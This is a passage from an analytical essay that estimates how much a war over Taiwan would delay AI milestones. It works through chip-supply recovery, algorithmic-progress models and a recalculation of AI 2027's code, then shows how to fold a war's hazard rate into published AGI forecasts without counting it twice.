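The post takes the 20-month figure from a report but doesn't explain how it was calculated. "Catching up" suggests that 20 months is how long Samsung or Intel would need before they could make chips as good as TSMC's. They would then have to make them in TSMC's quantities. A new fab takes two to three years to build even in peacetime, so supply could recover in 20 months only if rivals converted existing production lines.

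The 15-year figure comes from a 2022 discussion among semiconductor policy specialists. They thought that replacing Taiwan's industry would cost trillions of dollars, and that even with the money, it would take time to get machines and trained engineers for new fabs. One specialist, from the US industry's trade association, expected the first replacement fabs to take at least a few years. He said that without Taiwanese engineers, nobody could be sure of matching TSMC's yields (the share of chips that work), so the world would be at least a decade behind. That is an informed opinion, but the discussion includes no calculation that produces 15 years.

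The figure looks too pessimistic for chips in general. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC* puts Taiwan's share of global semiconductor capacity at 22%. Losing that much would be a disaster, but it wouldn't take the world back to the early 2000s unless fabs elsewhere also stopped. They might, according to the 2022 discussion, because Samsung and Intel use Taiwanese materials that would take years to replace. The discussion's case is stronger for AI chips, because Taiwan makes nearly all of them.

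Other estimates fall in between. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect an invasion to delay transformative AGI "by years". The forum post *An invasion of Taiwan is uncomfortably likely* discusses the catastrophic risks of such a war but not its effect on chip supply. One commenter wrote that "naively" the fabs would be destroyed and timelines "pushed back a couple of years". Others thought the effect on chip supply might matter more than anything the post discussed.

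The Baker Institute (2024), a policy research centre in Texas, expects a coerced unification to disrupt technology supply chains "for years to come". It expects fighting or an allied embargo to cause a chip shortage substantially worse than the one during the COVID-19 pandemic.

These sources roughly agree that recovery would take years, but they probably all rely on the same few facts about how long fabs take to build, so their agreement is weak evidence that it would take two years rather than five.

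### What the recovery would depend on

Yadav and Reason, in *Evaluating Taiwan's tactics*, explain much of what would determine the recovery time but don't estimate it. They distinguish demolishing the fabs from sabotaging them. Engineers could leave the building intact but contaminate the mirrors in an EUV lithography machine, or tamper with the masks that carry a chip's design. Yadav and Reason find sabotage more credible than demolition, and point out that individual engineers might do it whatever their government decided.

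A sabotaged fab could restart much sooner than a destroyed one, provided Taiwan stayed independent and its foreign suppliers came back. If the machines were destroyed, recovery would depend heavily on ASML. According to Yadav and Reason, TSMC owns half of ASML's machines. Replacing them would probably take years, and every other chipmaker would be ordering more at the same time.

Engineers are also hard to replace. TSMC had about 73,000 employees when Yadav and Reason wrote, and they discuss the possibility of evacuating a small, crucial group to Japan or South Korea. This would make the fabs less useful to China and could speed up recovery elsewhere. But they think it's unlikely, because Taiwan would have to hold out long enough to identify the right people and get them off the island.

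Tom's Hardware reports the analyst's view that an invasion would also prevent South Korean chipmakers from replacing Taiwan's lost output. Samsung is one of the few alternatives to TSMC, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, lists Samsung and SK Hynix among the three companies that share the market for high-bandwidth memory. A war that stopped production at both would leave Micron as the only large supplier, so there would be too little memory for the logic chips made at new fabs in Arizona.

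AI companies could use older kinds of chips in the meantime. Yadav and Reason estimate that this could raise the cost of training a model by as much as 10 to 20 times. A company with a fixed budget would then get a tenth to a twentieth of the compute. If its compute would otherwise have grown 3.4-fold a year, as Dean projected for the leading company, it would lose about two to two and a half years of growth. This rough estimate assumes that chipmakers have enough spare capacity to make the older chips.

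*Open questions on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan*, a follow-up by one of the two authors, lists the effect on the pace of AI development among its unanswered questions.

### Two years without new chips

In Dean's forecast, the world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, grows 2.25-fold a year. If a war kept the stock flat for two years, it would end that period at 1/(2.25 × 2.25), or about a fifth, of its projected level.

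Assuming a flat stock of chips is a reasonable approximation of losing nine-tenths of new supply. If the remaining factories keep producing a tenth of the pre-war total, they add about 11% to the stock over the two years. Existing chips wear out or become obsolete, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that they typically last only a few years. If they last four years, about 16% of the stock would go out of use during the war. These effects nearly cancel, and in a shortage owners would probably keep old chips running longer.

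How far this sets AI back depends on what happens to algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models their improvement as

*dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute available for experiments. The parameter *β* is how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *λ* is how much extra experimental compute helps.

If *E* stops growing, algorithms keep improving, but more and more slowly. With *β* = 1, for example, each doubling of efficiency halves the speed of further improvement. Algorithms that used to improve 3.5-fold every year would improve 3.5-fold in total over the two years.

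The table shows what this does to effective compute. The delay is how long peacetime growth would take to close the gap.

| Algorithms during the two years | Effective compute at the end (start = 1) | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| No war: chips and algorithms both improve | 62 | – |
| Improve 3.5-fold a year, as before | 12 | 9 months |
| Improve 3.5-fold in total (*β* = 1) | 3.5 | 17 months |
| Stop improving | 1 | 24 months |

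A two-year interruption therefore delays AI by nine months to two years. The main result of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's paper, that time horizons grow in proportion to compute, corresponds to the last row. But they derive that result for a world in which algorithms have had time to adjust to slower compute growth, so it overstates the delay in the first years of a sudden freeze. It fits better for milestones long after the war, because algorithms that ran ahead of compute would improve slowly until compute caught up.

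The same model gives much longer delays for gradual slowdowns. Whitfill and colleagues apply it to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can complete them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it would on trend. This projection doesn't include a war, but it implies that if a war also left chip production growing slowly for a decade, the slow growth could delay AI more than the initial interruption.

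The model assumes that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress, so it excludes the possibility that AI systems doing research could rapidly improve algorithms on existing chips. If a war began after AI could do that, the delay could be even shorter than the nine months in the table.

### The recalculation of AI 2027

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* is mainly about whether China would overtake the United States and whether either country would then be able to slow down for safety. The post includes its code, so anyone can check the arithmetic. The code can also estimate a delay, although the post doesn't use it for that.

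The calculation starts in May 2025, when OpenBrain does 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations a month and DeepCent does 7.2 × 10²⁵. OpenBrain's compute grows about 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's grows fivefold. In May 2026, China pools its companies' compute, which multiplies DeepCent's by 2.5.

An invasion limits both countries to chips made at home, which the author estimates at a tenth or less of the former world market. That assumption is reasonable, given Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking. America's share of the former market falls from over 90% to between 5% and 7.5%, a 12- to 18-fold cut. The American government responds by giving OpenBrain its rivals' chips, which multiplies OpenBrain's compute by 2.5.

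The author then measures progress in two ways. In the "pro-compute" version, progress is proportional to compute, because superhuman AI researchers do more work when they have more chips. In the "anti-compute" version, progress is proportional to the square root of compute.

The post's figures contain small errors. For an invasion in November 2026, the author reports that in the pro-compute version both companies will have done 3 × 10²⁹ operations after 41 months. The code reproduces this if China never steals OpenBrain's model. With the theft, which the printed version includes, DeepCent draws level after 39 months. The author also gives the date as December 2028, but 41 months after May 2025 is October 2028. For an invasion in March 2026, the author reports that the companies draw level after 37 months, but the code gives 36.

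Calculating the delay also requires running the code without an invasion. The table compares how long OpenBrain takes to reach two totals in the pro-compute version, with the larger 18-fold cut. The smaller total is what OpenBrain would reach in peacetime by November 2027, when AI makes research 150 times faster in *AI 2027*'s race ending.

| Total operations | Peace | Invasion in November 2026, with pooling | Same invasion, no pooling |
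|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 30 months (November 2027) | 27 months (August 2027) | 38 months (July 2028) |
| 3 × 10²⁹ | 39 months (August 2028) | 41 months (October 2028) | 58 months (March 2030) |

With pooling, the invasion brings the 2027 milestone forward by three months. Pooling multiplies OpenBrain's compute by 2.5, equivalent to nine months of normal growth, which more than makes up for the chips it has lost by then. Without pooling, the same invasion delays the milestone by eight months and the larger total by a year and seven months. So the American government's response affects the result more than the invasion date or the exact size of the cut.

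Crediting all of this to the war is misleading, because the government could also pool the companies' chips in peacetime. If it pooled them in November 2026 with or without a war, losing Taiwan would delay OpenBrain by about two months on the smaller total and ten on the larger.

Three of the calculation's assumptions are more serious problems than its slips in arithmetic:

- **Production recovers quickly.** After the cut, the code lets America's supply of new chips grow 3.4-fold a year, starting immediately. It is back to its pre-war level in under two and a half years. If it stayed flat instead, the 58 months in the table would become 76, or September 2031.
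- **The square root doesn't follow from *AI 2027*.** Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute half of past progress to *growth* in compute, so that half would disappear if the stock stopped growing. In the anti-compute version, a company with a fixed stock keeps progressing at the same speed forever. That helps explain why an invasion in March 2026 delays the target in this version by less than a month.
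- **China loses no chips.** The post says that both countries would have only domestic chips, but the code reduces only America's supply.

### When China's losses change the date

The third assumption matters because most timeline forecasts estimate when anyone will build AGI, so they depend on whichever country builds it first. Without pooling, OpenBrain needs 58 months to reach the larger total and DeepCent needs 41. The world is then delayed by only two months, compared with 19 for OpenBrain.

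DeepCent is this fast because the formula in *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* multiplies its compute by five every year, with or without TSMC. Including the pooling in May 2026, its compute grows about 600-fold in 41 months, which would be extremely hard even in peacetime. In *AI 2027*, nearly half of China's new compute in the year to mid-2026 is smuggled or imported. If the invasion halved DeepCent's supply of new chips and growth then continued at the same rate, DeepCent would need 45 months, and the world's delay would be six months.

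Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an invasion would damage the West's AI development much more than China's, and could give China a decisive advantage. The post on Taiwan war timelines presents this as less certain, since China also depends on Taiwan's chips. This disagreement affects a forecast date only if China is close enough to reach the forecast milestone before American chip supply recovers.

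### Could a war speed AI up?

War often leads governments to spend heavily on military technology, and some people think a war over Taiwan could bring AGI forward. The probability on Manifold's thinly traded market on this question was 18%. In principle, the government could speed up AGI by redirecting existing chips or by paying for more research and production.

Redirecting chips is more plausible because it works immediately. In the recalculation, pooling could outweigh the lost supply for a milestone less than a year away. Moving chips from customers to research would help in the same way. But the gain comes only once. After about nine months, the leading company would have about as much compute as it would have had in peacetime without pooling, and after that it would have less.

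Extra money would be less useful during the war because there would be few chips to buy. It would also have to make up for a collapse in private investment. According to an estimate in Insurance Journal (2026), a war between the United States and China would reduce American GDP by 6.6% and Chinese GDP by 11% in the first year. The article also warns that stock markets, which increasingly depend on optimism about AI, could crash. If capital spending on AI reached $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI thinks is possible soon, and a crash then halved it, governments would have to spend about $500 billion a year just to replace the lost investment.

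One Manifold trader argued that the war would probably be too short for military research to outweigh the damage to the chip supply. That is a good point about the fighting itself, but research spending could continue for years afterwards if the war left two hostile countries racing to rebuild. After a two-year freeze, the world's stock of compute would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year, instead of 2.25-fold, to catch up with its prewar trend within five years. The war would have increased the supply of compute only after that point. Growth that fast seems unlikely while the world is still replacing TSMC, though governments might manage it in the 2030s.

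If leaders came to see AGI as important during a war, the post on Taiwan war timelines predicts that governments would start secret crash programmes with little room for safety research. Such a programme might get more out of each chip than competing companies do, if it stopped them from duplicating each other's experiments. But the post also predicts attacks on fabs and data centres, which could easily delay AI by more than the crash programmes speed it up.

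A war is therefore most likely to speed AI up if it starts within about a year of the milestone and the government pools its country's chips almost immediately. If the milestone is five years away and new chip supply stops for about two years, a delay of one to two years is a more reasonable central estimate. A longer estimate is reasonable if production elsewhere is slow to recover.

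## How much a forecast changes when the war is included

A war that would delay AI by two or three years changes a forecast only to the extent that it is likely to come before the milestone. A rough correction needs three numbers: how far away the milestone would be without a war, the hazard rate of war, and the delay a war would cause. Here a war means a blockade or an invasion that stops most of Taiwan's chip exports, not a quarantine that lets the chips through.

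### A rough correction

Suppose a milestone would arrive in exactly *N* years without a war, war has a constant hazard rate *h*, and any war that starts before the milestone delays it by *D* years. Then

*chance that war comes first = 1 − (1 − h)^N*

*average delay = D × chance that war comes first*

If the chance of war is 5% a year, the chance that war comes first is about 14% for a milestone 3 years away and 40% for one 10 years away. If the war causes a three-year delay, the average delays are 0.4 and 1.2 years, respectively.

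| Hazard rate per year | Years to milestone without war | Chance that war comes first | Average delay if war costs 1.5 years | If war costs 3 years | If war costs 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 6% | 0.1 years | 0.2 years | 0.4 years |
| 2% | 10 | 18% | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 5% | 3 | 14% | 0.2 years | 0.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 5% | 10 | 40% | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
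| 10% | 3 | 27% | 0.4 years | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 10% | 10 | 65% | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 3.9 years |

These inputs are illustrative. The hazard rates cover most of the range that forecasting crowds imply. A delay of 1.5 years is in the middle of the estimate for a two-year loss of new chips, and a six-year delay represents a very slow recovery.

The number of years until the milestone matters about as much as the annual risk of war. A forecaster who puts that risk at 2% and expects AGI in 10 years needs a slightly larger correction than one who puts it at 5% and expects AGI in 3 years.

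The table assumes that every war delays AI, but traders on Manifold's tiny market gave an 18% chance that a war would bring it forward. If 18% of wars brought AI forward by one year and the rest delayed it by three, the average delay would be about 2.3 years, and the corrections in the three-year column would shrink by about a quarter.

### Wars that start just before the milestone

The formula adds the full delay even if war breaks out a month before the milestone, when nearly all the chips needed to reach it are already in data centres. This makes the correction too large for near dates.

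A more realistic war might halve the speed of AI progress for six years. It would still delay milestones by up to three years, but the delay would build up gradually, so a milestone that was one year away when the war began would arrive only one year late. At a 5% hazard rate, the average delay for a milestone 3 years away then falls from 0.4 years to 0.2. For a milestone 10 years away, it falls only from 1.2 years to 1.1, because most of the wars start early enough to cause the full three-year delay.

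The correction to the medians that the AI Futures Project published in April 2026 is therefore small. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder would move by one to four months, and Lifland's by five to seven. The lower figure in each range assumes that the war halves the speed of progress, and the higher one counts the full three years as lost.

The constant hazard rate is another simplification. Grodd, Weber and Wolkewitz (2024), in *Stacked probability plots of the extended illness-death model using constant transition hazards*, use a similar model for hospital patients, who may catch an infection that changes their chances of being discharged. They call constant hazards "a huge simplification". Their model predicted a steep rise in infections from the start, but in the patient data the rise began only on about the fourth day.

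The risk of war over Taiwan may also start low, since American officials consider an invasion before 2028 unlikely. If the annual chance of war is 1% for two years and about 6% after that, the ten-year risk is still 40%, but the risk within three years falls from 14% to 8%. Forecasters with short timelines can therefore reasonably make a smaller correction than the table suggests, even if they accept the same ten-year risk as everyone else.

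### Why the late tail moves more than the median

The next table replaces the single date with a lognormal distribution, which has a long right tail. Without a war, the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 90% chance within 20. The table then adds a war with a 5% hazard rate that delays the milestone by a fixed three years.

| Percentile | Years to milestone without war | With the risk of war | Shift |
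|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1.3 | 1.3 | Less than a month |
| 50th | 5.0 | 5.7 | 0.7 years |
| 75th | 10.4 | 11.8 | 1.4 years |
| 90th | 20.0 | 22.1 | 2.1 years |

The late dates move about three times as far as the median because slow AI progress leaves more time for a war to start. A forecaster who publishes only a median therefore leaves out most of the effect.

However, if the forecaster reports probabilities instead of dates, including the war seems to change the long-range forecast less than the short-range one. The chance of reaching the milestone within 5 years falls from 50% to 45%, while the chance within 20 years falls from 90% to 88%. Each year near the 20-year deadline has so little probability that even a long delay moves little of the total past it.

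A long tail alone is not evidence that a forecaster has included a war. The AI Futures Project projects that growth in compute and labour will slow, and that slowdown would produce a long tail even if there were never a war.

### A test for whether the war is included

The weighted-average rule gives the same 45%. At a 5% hazard rate, there is a 77% chance of no war within five years, in which case the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by then. There is a 23% chance of war, in which case the milestone has a 29% chance. (This includes futures where it arrives before the war.)

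*0.77 × 50% + 0.23 × 29% = 45%*

A forecaster who accepts the numbers on the left has to accept the 45%. One who accepts them but still puts the overall chance at 50% is giving a forecast that assumes no war.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule as one of ten tests for AI systems that make forecasts. It treats the systems' probabilities as betting odds and calculates the profit a trader could guarantee by betting on contradictions between them. More consistent systems tended to be more accurate, but when the researchers built a forecaster that corrected its own contradictions, its accuracy did not improve. Passing the test shows only that a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a forecaster could pass with a very inaccurate estimate of the risk of war.

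A forecaster can also run the test privately. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025) describes an expert who first gives an event a 10% chance. The expert then estimates the chance of a related event, and the chance of the original event both if the related one happens and if it doesn't. Combining these estimates gives 13%. Molly treats the gap as information about what the expert had not yet considered. If an AI forecaster's estimate falls from 50% to 45% after the same exercise with a war over Taiwan, the forecaster probably left the war out of the first estimate.

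Molly measures a question's importance by how much its answer would reduce uncertainty about another question. By that measure, learning whether a war will start in the next five years would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether the milestone in the example arrives by then. Most forecasters should therefore spend more time on the speed of AI progress than on Taiwan, but a forecast that claims to include everything should still include the risk of war.

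Forecasting sites can already collect the missing numbers. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains how users can submit their own conditional questions. Users could submit a pair about AGI by 2035, with and without a blockade of Taiwan by 2030, and anyone could then check the crowd's answers against its overall forecast.

### No-war forecasts and open questions

Medical statisticians use the term "competing risk" for an event that interferes with the one they are studying. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* defines it broadly enough to include an event that only changes the chance of the other, so the term can apply to a war that delays AGI without preventing it.

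A common mistake in medical research is to treat patients who had a competing event, one that prevents the outcome being studied, as if they had left the study. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that researchers have interpreted the result as the probability of the outcome in "an ideal world" where the competing event doesn't exist. Similarly, a timeline model that extends a trend from peaceful years gives a forecast for a world without a war over Taiwan.

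*Competing risks data in clinical oncology* (Kim, 2024) gives an example of this method overstating both risks. For 81 patients who had an intensive form of transplant, the method gave a 58% chance of dying from the treatment within three years and a 50% chance of relapsing first. These add up to 108%, which is impossible because the two outcomes exclude each other. The correct figures were 50% and 30%.

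The example forecast has the same problem. The milestone has a 74% chance of arriving within 10 years if there is no war, and war has a 40% chance of starting in that time if the milestone doesn't arrive. These can't be the chances of each coming first, because they add up to 114%. When both are possible, the milestone has a 61% chance of coming first within 10 years and war has a 24% chance. In most of the cases where war comes first, the milestone still arrives eventually, but later.

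Answers to an open question about when AGI will arrive should already include the chance of a war. If a trend model gives a median of 5.0 years and an open question gives 5.7, the two forecasts could reflect the same view of AI progress and differ only in whether they count the risk of war. Averaging them would include about half of the war's effect, so the result would not estimate the arrival date either with that risk or without it.

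In July 2026, Metaculus's median for its general AI question was October 2032. If war has a hazard rate of 5% and would delay general AI by three years, forecasters who fully included that risk should have had a median of about January 2032 assuming no war. At the 12% hazard rate implied by Metaculus's own blockade odds, the no-war median should have been around mid-2031. If forecasters would still give October 2032 when assuming no war, they have left the risk of war out of a forecast that should include it.

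### Counting the war twice

The Metaculus median probably already includes the risk of war, so pushing it back another eight months because of Taiwan would count that risk twice. The error can be much larger if the forecaster multiplies probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's war factor of 70% lowers a 50% forecast to 35%. A reader who thinks the 35% assumes no war and applies the factor again gets about 25%.

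Double counting is harder to notice when the first adjustment is already in the model's inputs. For example, a modeller might lower projected compute growth because of geopolitical risk and then add a war term as well. A modeller can also double count by adding separate delays for a blockade and an invasion that cut off the same chips.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a crowd forecast includes the war when most of the forecasters never considered it. A reader who can't tell which mistake is more likely should treat the uncorrected and fully corrected dates as a range. A forecaster building a new estimate can avoid both mistakes more easily by starting with a number that definitely excludes the war and adding the war's effect once.

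### If AI progress changes the risk of war

So far we have assumed that the chance of war is the same whether AI progresses quickly or slowly. That is unlikely to be exactly right, since AI could affect whether and when China attacks.

The weighted-average rule still holds if war and the pace of AI progress are linked. But a forecaster can then no longer use a trend from peaceful years as the no-war forecast, because AI may progress more slowly in the futures that stay peaceful.

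The effect of a link depends on its direction. In the next table, a milestone is equally likely to be 3 or 10 years away without a war, and a war delays it by three years.

| Link between AI and war | Hazard rate if 3 years away | Hazard rate if 10 years away | Average delay if 3 years away | Average delay if 10 years away | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 0.4 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
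| Fast AI provokes war | 10% | 2% | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.7 years |
| Fast AI deters war | 2% | 10% | 0.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |

If fast AI progress provokes war, as in most of the scenarios with a Chinese attack, the early dates move more and the late tail moves less than they would if war and AI progress were unrelated, which reverses the usual pattern in this example. If an American lead deters China, as Anthropic expects, the late tail moves even further than it would if the two were unrelated. The overall average changes much less than either end of the distribution.

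Fear of AI would probably also raise the risk of war most in the last year or two before the milestone. A war that late has less time to delay AI by cutting off new chips, so the correction to the forecast grows more slowly than the risk. But a war in which the two countries attack each other's data centres could cause a long delay even just before the milestone.

Forecasters can't settle the direction of the link with historical data. Kim calls the assumption that competing events are independent "untestable", because when a patient dies of one cause, no one can observe when the other would have killed them. *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm* describes the same difficulty in psychology experiments where people try to cancel an action they are about to take. Researchers model this as a race between two mental processes, but they can't observe every finishing time.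 Those studies can at least compare many cases, while forecasters will have only one history of AI and Taiwan.

### If chip production moves away from Taiwan

The delay should also shrink as other countries build fabs and packaging plants. One commenter on *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* expected a milder slowdown than people had predicted in the 2022 discussion, because TSMC's Arizona plant was already working. Suppose a war today would delay AI milestones by three years, a war 10 years from now would delay them by one, and the delay falls steadily in between. With a 5% hazard rate, the average delay for a milestone 10 years away is then 0.8 years, compared with 1.2 if a war at any time caused a three-year delay. The average for a milestone three years away hardly changes, because there is too little time to build new plants.

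This shifts the late tail of the forecast less than a fixed delay would. But if demand for AI chips keeps rising faster than production outside Taiwan over the next few years, a war in 2029 could cause a longer delay than one in 2026.

New plants abroad could also change the hazard rate. China would have less reason to attack Taiwan just to slow American AI, but the United States might be less willing to defend an island whose chips it no longer needed, as in the "Optimistic" timeline. In an unlucky case, moving production would cut the delay a war causes from 3 years to 1.5 but raise the hazard rate from 5% to 10%. The average delay would then stay at 0.4 years for a milestone 3 years away and fall from 1.2 years to 1.0 for one 10 years away.
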